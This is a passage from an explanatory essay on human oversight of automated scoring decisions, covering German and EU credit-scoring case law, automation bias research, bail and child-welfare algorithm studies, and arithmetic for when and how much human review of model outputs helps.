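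Appeal courts in Munich and Nuremberg asked for specific proof. In OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the court saw no basis for an injunction unless the claimant could point to a decision that rested substantially on the score. According to OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025), the claimant there had argued that companies often require a favourable report before they will consider a contract at all. In the terms used here, he claimed that s ≥ t comes first and f comes later. He may well have been right, but t is internal to the bank and applicants can't see it.

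Bamberg's appeal court (OLG Bamberg) set an even stricter test in its January 2026 order, *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026). It held that producing or sending a score isn't enough to trigger Article 22, which applies only if no third party steps in on its own responsibility before the effect occurs. That is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's ruling, unless a bank that follows the score automatically doesn't count as stepping in.

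On 21 October 2026, Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), ruled on how claimants can show that a credit score was decisive. Four people had demanded fuller explanations of their scores from the credit agency SCHUFA, and an appeal court in Dresden had largely agreed with them. The BGH sent the cases back because the Dresden judges hadn't checked whether the scores were decisive. Claimants must in principle show that they were, but courts will presume it if SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company made an adverse decision at around the same time, as dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. SCHUFA can rebut the presumption, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*, a German consumer article.

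A bank that checks a score and refuses a loan on the same day may have refused it because of the applicant's income, so the timing is weak evidence that the score led to the refusal. But the applicant can't inspect the bank's process. SCHUFA may not be able to either, but it has a contract with the bank and can ask for records. The BGH has in effect made the scorer bear the risk of not knowing how its clients use its scores, which seems fair to me in a dispute between a credit bureau and a borrower.

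Nearly all of this litigation targets the provider. PayTechLaw found that people in Germany had sued only SCHUFA, not the banks that used its scores. In Austria, a complainant represented by the privacy group noyb named both the credit bureau KSV1870 and an energy supplier, according to Datenschutzbehörde (2025), a decision by the country's data protection authority. Naming both makes more sense when the bureau controls the score and the supplier controls the cut-off.

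### Germany's new scoring law and the future of Article 22

A new German law on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. The older provision regulated only the use of scores, so the Wiesbaden court doubted that the provision could authorise SCHUFA to produce them. The new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act covers both producing and using scores, and creates an exception to Article 22 for them. The text, in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), also bars the provider from basing scores on a person's age, sex, name or address, data from social networks, or payments into and out of bank accounts.

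The law divides the remaining duties in a way that suits a process split between two companies. Whoever produces a score must, on request, disclose the data and criteria used, the weights of the most influential ones, what the score means and who received it. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) points out that this duty applies whether or not the person was refused. It therefore closes much of the gap that worried the CJEU without anyone having to prove how a bank used the score.

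People can contest a decision based on a score, give their own view and have a human decide. The law grants this right against "a controller", an organisation responsible for the data processing, but does not specify whether that is the scorer or the bank. Since the right concerns the decision, people would most naturally exercise it against the bank, but a court may have to confirm this. The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that a draft failed to provide legal certainty, and criticised the absolute ban on address data.

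Article 22 may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, described the aim as moving away from the general ban and making automated decisions easier. Member states seem less keen. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, a draft of their first compromise text omitted the change. The BGH was still applying the existing article in October 2026.

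### Testing for real authority

The courts had to infer reliance from the timing of a refusal or the purpose of a scoring model. An auditor with access to the deployer's records can measure it more directly, starting with the override rate, which is the share of cases in which staff depart from the outcome the model's output would have produced.

A low override rate doesn't by itself show whether staff are catching the model's mistakes. Suppose two lenders each process 10,000 applications, and staff at each correctly override 100 outcomes, a rate of 1%. If the model made 110 mistakes at the first lender and 1,000 at the second, 10 remain at the first and 900 at the second. The first lender's staff may be excellent supervisors with little to correct, while the second's may be approving almost everything unread, perhaps because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation despite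 evidence against it. A high rate is also ambiguous, because staff can overturn correct outcomes.

To tell these apart, the lender could have staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the score, then compare both sets of decisions with what happened later. The lender won't know whether refused applicants would have repaid unless it accepts a few of them as a trial, which costs money.

The override rate also depends on which cases an auditor counts. In the shortlist example, the deployer removed 10,000 of the 60,000 people it examined. If staff made those removals one at a time, the deployer could report an override rate of 17%, which would suggest active human control. Among the 940,000 people below the cut-off, the rate is zero. When the harm is exclusion, the useful figure is how often staff change a "no" to a "yes", which a combined rate for both kinds of override can hide completely.

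Next, an auditor should check whether an excluded person can get back in. The person must learn of the exclusion, have a way to raise it, and reach someone who can select them despite a low score. A complaints desk that can only ask the provider to recalculate the score does not meet the last condition. German lenders must now tell loan applicants the result of a database query if it leads to a refusal, according to Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the official gazette, so these applicants at least learn of the exclusion. People whom a recruiter's software never shortlisted may not know they were candidates, so getting back in depends on the deployer reviewing people below the cut-off without waiting for a complaint.

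Recovering even a few excluded people shows that the deployer can overrule the filter. If staff looked at a random 2,000 of the 940,000 excluded people and found 20 who were suitable, the deployer could admit those 20. It would also learn that about 1% of the excluded group, or some 9,400 people, probably deserved a place. It could then lower the cut-off or complain to the provider.

So it matters who can change the cut-off, t. A deployer usually controls it if it receives the underlying scores and someone there has permission to change the setting and enough information to choose a new one. If the deployer must accept the provider's "approve" and "decline" labels, it doesn't control t, even if its own staff issue the decisions.

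Even then, the provider can effectively move the cut-off by changing the model. If an update lowers everyone's score by 0.05, a bank that keeps t at 0.7 will refuse people who previously scored between 0.70 and 0.75, although nobody at the bank decided to become stricter. A bank that takes the top 60,000 is unaffected by a uniform shift, but an update that reorders people will still change who gets in. SCHUFA introduced a new score in March 2026, which uses twelve criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, and plans to retire the old one by the end of 2028. Each client that switches has to choose a new cut-off, and if it copies a value SCHUFA recommends, SCHUFA has in effect made the choice.

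## What human review of each case adds and where it fails

A bank that can't inspect a provider's model could still have someone read each case before the decision takes effect. Many laws treat this as the natural safeguard, and the public seems to agree. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that the vast majority of their participants wanted a person to monitor algorithmic decisions almost always. The argument for human-in-the-loop review has four premises:

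1. Reviewers have relevant information that the model lacks.
2. They notice when the model is wrong.
3. They have the time and power to act on what they notice.
4. Their changes do more good than harm.

The fourth doesn't follow from the other three, because a reviewer can catch real errors and still make decisions less accurate overall by overturning a larger number of correct ones.

### What a reviewer can know

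Child protection is a good test of the first premise. In one Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. A model scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years, based mostly on the family's past contact with child protection. It doesn't use the new allegation, which the team hears. A child with no history could therefore get a low score even if the caller clearly describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate.

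In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children in this county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams could see scores for only some families. Injury-related hospitalisations were 21% lower among children whose scores were available, although teams investigated the same share of families overall, about 30%. The reduction did not come from investigating more of the high-scoring families. The score seems to have helped teams interpret the new allegation using the family's history, and nearly all the benefit came in complex cases, such as those where the team's notes recorded uncertainty.

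This shows that a score can improve workers' decisions, but the argument for review depends on workers improving on the score. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law did not allow it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the best result the county could have had by investigating the top 30% of scores, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. The teams did better than this estimate, but the difference was not statistically significant. This reasonably supports the first premise in a setting where the designers deliberately left some information to the humans.

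In an experiment, Sele and Chugunova asked 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict how American pupils would rank in a maths test. Each participant saw nine facts about a pupil and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The model used the same nine facts, so participants could add only general knowledge. Those who could adjust the recommendations made the final predictions less accurate, and they were less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors. A bank employee who sees only a score and the fields behind it is in much the same position.

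### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence on the second premise comes from a software fault in a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016 to help staff on its child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. The county later discovered that the tool had been showing some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies whether call workers followed those scores.

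A call worker hears the allegation and can look up records on the family, including its criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare. The tool condenses such records into a score from 1 to 20. One model estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from home, and another estimates the chance of a further call about the child. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also displays a "mandatory screen-in" label. Despite the label, the worker can decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

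The fault made some database queries return zeros in place of the true values. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores shown. Most of the differences were small. The researchers excluded calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation. That left 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that let them compare decisions before and after the launch.

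Workers responded to the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it was introduced, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose correct score belonged in the mandatory group. They also often departed from the tool's recommendation. They investigated 66% of all cases that displayed the mandatory label and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. Because the 66% includes the mistaken labels, the gap between correctly and mistakenly labeled cases is a little wider than nine points.

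Workers coped better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of the under-scored group but only 15% of the rest, so the extra attention appears to have been justified. Scores that were too high made less difference to workers' decisions, except in the top band.

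De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can guard against a model's errors. Their study supports this, but it doesn't show that workers recognised faulty scores. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw. They could have done this by forming their own view from the call and the records, without suspecting the tool. An "error" here means a score that differs from what the model should have calculated. A harder question is whether workers can tell when a correctly calculated score is a bad prediction about a child.

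The conditions were also unusually good. Workers could open the original records, which held the correct values, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped. A bank that buys a score usually can't see the provider's inputs, and staff hired after the bank adopted the model may never have assessed an applicant without it.

### Automation bias and anchoring

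Automation bias takes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The hotline workers avoided many errors of both kinds, but other professionals have done much worse.

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The error rate was far higher than a hospital would tolerate, but the result may be no less worrying for a more accurate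 system, because radiologists who rarely see an error have even less reason to look for one.

Most other estimates are lower. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public, and classes 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other as automation bias. Participants in those rounds could confirm the right answer by eye, which a loan officer can't do.

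Automation bias also seems to depend on expertise and motivation. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in tasks such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. When experts did work resembling their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the bias among committed professionals, though perhaps not among clerks with a daily quota of files.

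The order in which reviewers see information also affects their judgement. People tend to start from the first figure or opinion they see and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with mock criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In the first of their two experiments, 150 people in Spain read testimonies that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. About half saw an AI verdict before giving their own judgement, and the others judged first. In the last of three cases, the AI gave a wrong verdict that contradicted the testimonies. This reduced accuracy, particularly among people who saw the verdict before judging.

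In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read each image before they saw any AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (9.6 among students). That is a far smaller drop than in the mammography experiment. The tasks differ, so the order can't explain the whole difference, but hiding the score until a reviewer has recorded a view seems a sensible precaution. It also removes much of the time saving that made the score attractive.

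Public bodies commonly show officials a score before they decide. In Catalonia, prison officials see an inmate's risk rating from a system called RisCanvi, then confirm or change it. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with the rating only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. A group with that rate could still be high risk if other inmates reoffend much less. But an official who takes "high risk" to mean "will reoffend" would be wrong about four times in five, and the system doesn't display the 18% figure.

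### Time and the freedom to disagree

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates monitoring from intervention because noticing an error doesn't help if the reviewer can't act on it. A reviewer needs to see the relevant signs in time and recognise them, and also needs the opportunity, ability and resources to change the outcome. Whether reviewers have enough time depends largely on staffing. In Colorado, about a quarter of the discussions lasted 15 minutes or more, which for a team of five means over an hour of staff time on one family.

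Institutions can easily give reviewers the formal power to override, but reviewers also need to feel safe using it. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Among marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shields the judge from some of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. For a loan officer, the same wish to avoid blame favors refusing applicants with low scores. If such an applicant defaults, the officer who approved the loan has to explain why, whereas nobody is likely to hear about a good applicant whom the officer refused.

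Policies and research often leave these details out. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that many invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule. The third premise requires all three to be specified.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

Bail is one of the few settings where researchers have measured the fourth premise directly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined judges in a large American city who received a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

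A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested, so simply comparing misconduct rates would be unfair. Angelova and colleagues instead compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. They couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if free, but they could estimate it from similar defendants whom other judges had released, because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

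On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

All of these judges could see information that the algorithm didn't use. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. Extra information may therefore not help much, because reviewers may use it badly. The result is easier to interpret for bail than for most decisions, since the law requires these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A social worker or lender with several aims could look bad on one measure while doing well on the others.

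Experiments in other fields fit this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

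*AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds much the same. People and AI together showed a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the two alone. The update excludes simple predictive models, so the older review is closer to bulk scoring. Both reviews count against having people review scores, because an organisation usually buys a model believing that it predicts better than its staff. More hopefully, *AutoAnalysis* also finds that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but the Colorado teams worked that way, with a model summarising the past and people assessing the new report.

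The legal scholar Ben Green reached a harsher conclusion from earlier research in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), which surveyed 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input. An agency can satisfy the first kind by having a person rubber-stamp the algorithm's output. Human discretion often makes decisions worse, as with bail. For "meaningful" input, the documents tend to ask for reviewers who can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green finds little evidence that being able to disagree or understanding the algorithm improves decisions, and strong evidence that weighing all the relevant information is very hard to achieve.

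Green also points out that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than staff, but then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Green thinks oversight policies therefore give false comfort and let agencies keep using bad algorithms, while frontline staff take the blame. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or drop it.

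This goes somewhat further than the evidence. Green mentions the Allegheny study only in passing, and the Colorado trial came later. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, cites evidence that algorithmic recommendations lost influence over judges over time, so automation bias isn't the usual failure everywhere. "Drop it" is also poor advice if unaided staff would do worse. But Green's practical proposal is good: an agency would have to produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and get public approval, before using the algorithm.

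### The break-even condition

A little arithmetic shows why competent reviewers can do harm. Let N be the number of cases and p the share that the model gets wrong. Reviewers catch and correct a share d of those errors, and they wrongly overturn a share f of the correct decisions. They therefore remove N × p × d mistakes and add N × (1 − p) × f new ones. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, review helps only if

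p × d > (1 − p) × f

or, solving for the model's error rate,

p > f / (d + f)

Suppose a lender's model handles 40,000 applications and gets 1% of them wrong (p = 1%). The lender's reviewers catch 60% of the model's errors (d = 60%) but wrongly overturn 2% of its correct decisions (f = 2%). The model makes 400 errors, and the reviewers catch 240 of them, leaving 160. They also overturn 792 of the 39,600 correct decisions, so the total number of mistakes rises from 400 to 952.

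These reviewers catch most of the errors and spoil only 2% of the correct decisions, but they still introduce more errors than they fix because correct decisions outnumber errors by 99 to 1. To break even at this error rate, they could spoil no more than about 0.6% of correct decisions.

With d and f unchanged, the result depends on how good the model is:

| Model error rate (p) | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Change in total mistakes |
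|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24 | 799 | +775 |
| 1% | 240 | 792 | +552 |
| 5% | 1,200 | 760 | −440 |
| 10% | 2,400 | 720 | −1,680 |

Human review breaks even when the model's error rate is about 3.2%. If a provider reduces that rate from 5% to 1%, the same reviewers, working the same way, go from useful to harmful.

The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. If a model error that stands does harm A and a wrongful override does harm B, review helps when p × d × A > (1 − p) × f × B. In the example with p = 1%, A has to be more than 3.3 times B. If the 40,000 cases were hotline calls that a model would close without a visit, reviewers would find 240 children in danger and order 792 unnecessary visits, which most people would accept. If the model's error rate were 0.1%, they would find 24 children and order 799 unnecessary visits, which is much harder to defend.

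The calculation should also include the reviewers' pay. Suppose A is $1,000 and B is $200. At p = 1%, review saves $240,000 and causes $158,400 in losses. The net saving is about $2 for each of the 40,000 cases, which would pay for very little reading time.

Few organisations know their own d and f, and the Allegheny figures show how easily they could get them wrong. Workers declined to investigate 43% of the cases with a mistaken mandatory label and somewhat under 34% of those with a correct one. If these were d and f, review would do harm unless at least about two labels in five were mistaken. But this calculation assumes that the county should have investigated every correctly labelled case. The score didn't include the new allegation, so some of those overrides were surely right. To measure f, an organisation needs to know the right answer in each case as well as the model's answer.

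In experiments, researchers often know the correct answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looks at cases where a person's first decision differs from the AI's recommendation, and measures how often the person accepts the advice when it is correct and when it is wrong. A deployer could run the same test on past cases with known outcomes.

It could also try to lower f by limiting the grounds for an override. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested such a rule with language models as the reviewers. When one model could override decisions freely, it corrected 2 and spoiled 7. When it had to document a specific violation to change a decision, it corrected 1 and spoiled none. People may behave differently, but a rule that blocks their bad overrides will also block some good ones.

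The condition applies to any group of cases, and p usually differs between groups. Suppose half of the lender's 400 errors are among the 2,000 applications closest to the cut-off, an error rate of 10%. Reviewers would catch 120 of those errors and wrongly overturn 36 correct decisions. Reviewing only those 2,000 applications would do more good than reviewing all 40,000.

### Consistency, delay and individual harm

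The main advantage of human-in-the-loop oversight is that a reviewer can catch an error before the decision takes effect and prevent the harm. A supervisor over the loop may learn of the harm months later from averages, or never. This advantage matters most when the harm cannot be undone, but it is limited to the errors that reviewers catch.

Human review makes decisions less consistent than a cut-off does, because a reviewer may treat two people with the same score differently. In the bail study, hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while on release made the weaker judges release fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them later. The drop reached about 12 percentage points. The stronger judges showed no such reaction.

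A consistent model can still be unfair if it is consistently wrong about a group. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than staff did without it, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. Staff had investigated many Black children with low scores, and did so less once they could see the scores, though the trial included few Black children. Staff and the algorithm each seem to have corrected some of the other's bias. But Green cites studies in which American judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

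Delay can itself cause harm. Someone whose card payment is waiting for a reviewer can't pay for a hotel room, and a family in urgent need of a benefit may prefer a quick decision with a 2% risk of error to a careful one next month. Reviewers also cost money that an organisation could spend on improving the model or answering complaints properly.

Dignity and contestability are harder to measure. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. A reviewer can listen to a person's explanation before deciding, whereas someone with only a right to human intervention after an automated decision has to discover the mistake, complain and wait. But a human decision isn't always easier to challenge. An applicant who knows the cut-off and the inputs can show that an input is wrong, but a loan officer's bad feeling is very difficult to disprove.

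### Decisions that call for individual consideration

The break-even condition measures only how often decisions turn out right, and for some decisions that isn't enough. A court that sentences someone, or an agency that takes a child from its parents, owes those people an examination of their own circumstances, and a model with fixed inputs can't respond to a fact that nobody thought to include. The duty holds even if the examination doesn't lower the error rate. Few people would accept conviction by a formula just because it was right slightly more often than a jury. On this view, treating people properly means accepting that review will spoil some decisions, just as we accept that trials are slow and sometimes reach the wrong verdict.

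This is the best argument for keeping a person in the loop, and better statistics can't refute it. But it only supports review in which someone considers the case, and a clerk who clicks "confirm" after ten seconds hasn't done that. European guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR likewise requires oversight to be more than "just a token gesture". Green objects that none of the policies calling for meaningful oversight defines how much is enough.

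In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, since the score is pointless unless it changes some sentences, which is what the court was worried about. Judges could instead use the score to identify questions that they must then answer from the facts of the case. That would require more work from them and be hard for an appeal court to check.

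The Colorado teams come closer to individual consideration than anything else described here. They read out the allegation before looking at the score, have information that the model lacks, and talk until they agree on what to do. Few organisations would pay for that on every credit card application, and they probably shouldn't. They could instead apply a rule that people can read, and give anyone who objects a proper hearing with someone who can change the result. Token review is worse than this alternative, because it lets the organisation tell people that someone considered their case when nobody did.

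## When manual review is operationally feasible

An organisation may want people to review its cases but lack the staff to do it. In the footnote to the harm matrix in its 2020 framework, PDPC lets organisations consider whether it is "operationally feasible or meaningful" to involve a person. Its examples are driverless cars and high-speed financial trading, where it calls a human in the loop unfeasible.

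PDPC defines neither "operationally" nor "feasible". A workable definition is that review is operationally feasible if people can do it in the time available, at a bearable cost, and well enough to make a difference. Organisations easily forget the last condition because reviewers are much easier to count than the mistakes they catch.

### Grab's 5,000 allocations a minute

PDPC's fullest illustration is Grab's ride-hailing model, which factors in drivers' preferences, such as where they like to start and end the day. According to PDPC, Grab considered it "not technically feasible" for people to handle over 5,000 allocations a minute.

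If checking an allocation took 15 seconds, Grab would need 1,250 people at work at any moment, and several times as many on the payroll to cover nights and weekends. That would be technically possible but far too expensive for checking taxi rides. The better reasons against manual review are that every passenger would wait longer for a car, the checker would have no information about the trip that the model lacked, and a poor allocation usually means only a longer wait or a less convenient trip.

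Grab's conclusion is surely right. But "not feasible" lumps together several obstacles, and an organisation can remove some of them more easily than others.

### Volume, deadline, expertise and cost

Volume is the easiest limit to calculate:

reviewers needed = (cases × share reviewed × minutes per case) ÷ productive minutes per reviewer

If each case takes 3 minutes to review and each reviewer has 120 productive hours (7,200 minutes) a month after meetings, training and leave, one reviewer can handle 2,400 cases a month. An organisation with 2,000,000 cases a month would need about 833 reviewers to review them all, or about 17 to review 2%.

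Staffing depends as much on the time each review takes as on the share of cases reviewed. Cases picked for review tend to be the difficult ones, and if they take 10 minutes each, the 2% needs 56 reviewers. An organisation can also reach almost any staffing figure it wants by assuming quicker reviews. At 20 seconds a case, 93 people could get through all 2,000,000, but they would probably notice very little.

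The formula uses monthly totals, so it ignores deadlines. If seventeen reviewers work in shifts around the clock, just under three are on duty at a time. They can handle the roughly 56 selected cases that arrive in an average hour. If 300 arrive in a busy hour and each needs an answer within the hour, the organisation needs 15 people on duty. For a card payment at a till, no number of reviewers is enough, because a single review takes too long. The organisation can sometimes let the decision take effect and review it the next day. That works for a fee that a bank can refund, but not for a declined payment that made someone miss a flight.

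A shortage of qualified reviewers is harder to fix than a shortage of reviewing time. Many breast screening programmes, including Germany's, require two radiologists to read each scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a shortage of radiologists in screening programmes, where they read hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer. Guidelines that extend screening to more age groups will add to the work. Even if a health service raises salaries, training a new breast radiologist takes years.

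*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by an employee of the database company MongoDB, cites McKinsey figures on the cost of human oversight. For a banking customer-service agent, oversight made up 70–75% of variable running costs, while the language model's usage charges made up 20–25%. This doesn't show that the oversight was expensive, since its share also rises when the software gets cheaper.

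Cost per case is more informative. If a reviewer costs $5,000 a month, three minutes of review costs about $2.08. Reviewing all 2,000,000 cases would cost about $4.2 million a month, while reviewing 2% would cost $85,000, or roughly 4 cents per case scored. A mortgage lender could easily absorb $2.08 per application, but that would be far too much to spend on a travel offer of the kind Travel Predict supports.

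### Choosing which cases to review

Most organisations that can't review every case can still review some. In selective review, the model scores every case, then software applies a routing rule that sends some cases to a queue and lets the decisions on the rest take effect. Reviewers decide the queued cases, and the organisation records each decision next to the one the model would have produced. Once it knows how the cases turned out, it can see where reviewers helped and change the rule.

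The simplest rule sends an application to manual review if its score falls within a chosen band, usually the riskiest scores or those closest to the cut-off. This takes almost no extra work because the scores already exist, but it misses the model's worst mistakes. If an applicant deserved 0.9 and the model gave 0.2, the score is far from a cut-off of 0.7, so nobody will read the application.

A better model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the same mammography software on past scans. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. But both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. The upgrade therefore improved routing mainly for cancers radiologists were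 already finding. Some interval cancers were probably invisible on the earlier scan, so a low score wasn't always a mistake.

Routing by uncertainty sends people the cases in which the model has low confidence. When a model produces a single probability, this is often similar to reviewing cases near the cut-off. Some systems also report confidence separately, and PDPC suggests using models that can detect variables in a case that are new to the model and flag them to a person. Routing by uncertainty misses mistakes made with high confidence, and it works poorly when confidence is weakly related to accuracy, as it can be.

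Routing by stakes selects cases for human review by how much harm a mistake could do, regardless of how likely the model is to be wrong. The Business Times article suggests that a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient may need human judgement, while an agent that assembles documents within tight permissions may not. It also suggests considering whether anyone can reverse the action.

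Routing cases to review by their stakes misses small harms that add up. If a fault overcharges 200,000 customers by $10 each, they lose $2 million, but no single case would qualify for review. It also depends on whose stakes the organisation counts. A bank that ranks cases by its own possible losses will review a wealthy customer's $50,000 loan before a $400 overdraft that would pay someone's rent. A provider that doesn't know the intended use can't route by stakes.

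Random sampling is the only one of these methods that gives every case a chance of review, including those that look ordinary. It also gives a fair estimate of the error rate among decisions that nobody reads. But it corrects very few of those errors. If 0.5% of 2,000,000 automatic decisions are wrong, a sample of 2,000 will contain about 10 of the 10,000 mistakes.

A review sample with no errors can still leave many wrong decisions undetected. If n randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a sample of 2,000, that limit is 0.15%, or up to 3,000 wrong decisions a month at a volume of two million. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 would appear in a sample of this size less than one time in five.

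Because the rules miss different cases, it makes sense to combine them. With 40,000 reviews a month, an organisation could assign 30,000 to cases near the cut-off, 8,000 to high-stakes cases and 2,000 to a random sample. The organisation needs the random sample to know whether it chose the other 38,000 well, though managers will be tempted to drop it because nearly all of those cases will be fine.

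### How good the reviewers need to be

The staffing formula assumes that every review is equally good. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the company Scale AI, calculated how the amount of review changes when reviewers make mistakes. The study gave 750 clinical audits to each of 16 AI systems. In one type of audit, the system searches a patient's records to determine whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and a confidence percentage. A routing rule accepts the verdict if the confidence is high enough and otherwise sends the case to a clinician.

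The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = (1 − r) × a + r × q

where r is the share of cases that people review, a is the system's accuracy on the cases that nobody reviews, and q is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. Solving for r gives the share that people must review to reach a target R:

r = (R − a) ÷ (q − a)

Suppose the system is right 75% of the time and the target is 80%. Perfect reviewers would need to see 20% of cases. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time would need to see a third, and at 85% they would need to see half. At 80% they would have to review everything, and the AI would contribute nothing. These figures assume the system is still right 75% of the time on the cases that aren't reviewed. A good routing rule raises that accuracy by sending the doubtful cases to reviewers, so the share needed is smaller in practice.

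Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's confidence threshold on half of the audits and tested it on the other half. They repeated this for 31 reliability targets and five assumptions about the reviewers:

| Assumed accuracy of reviewers | Average share of cases reviewed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 38.9% |
| 95% | 44.6% |
| 90% | 53.0% |
| 85% | 65.1% |
| 80% | 76.3% |

With reviewers at 80%, 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target sent every case to a clinician, which amounts to not using the system.

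Shortening reviews may therefore save few staff if it makes reviewers less accurate. If the organisation with 2,000,000 cases had to review the same shares of its cases, it would need about 442 reviewers who are right 90% of the time and take 3 minutes a case. A manager might cut the review to 2 minutes to save a third of them. But if accuracy then fell to 80%, the share needing review would rise to 76.3%, and the organisation would still need about 424 reviewers.

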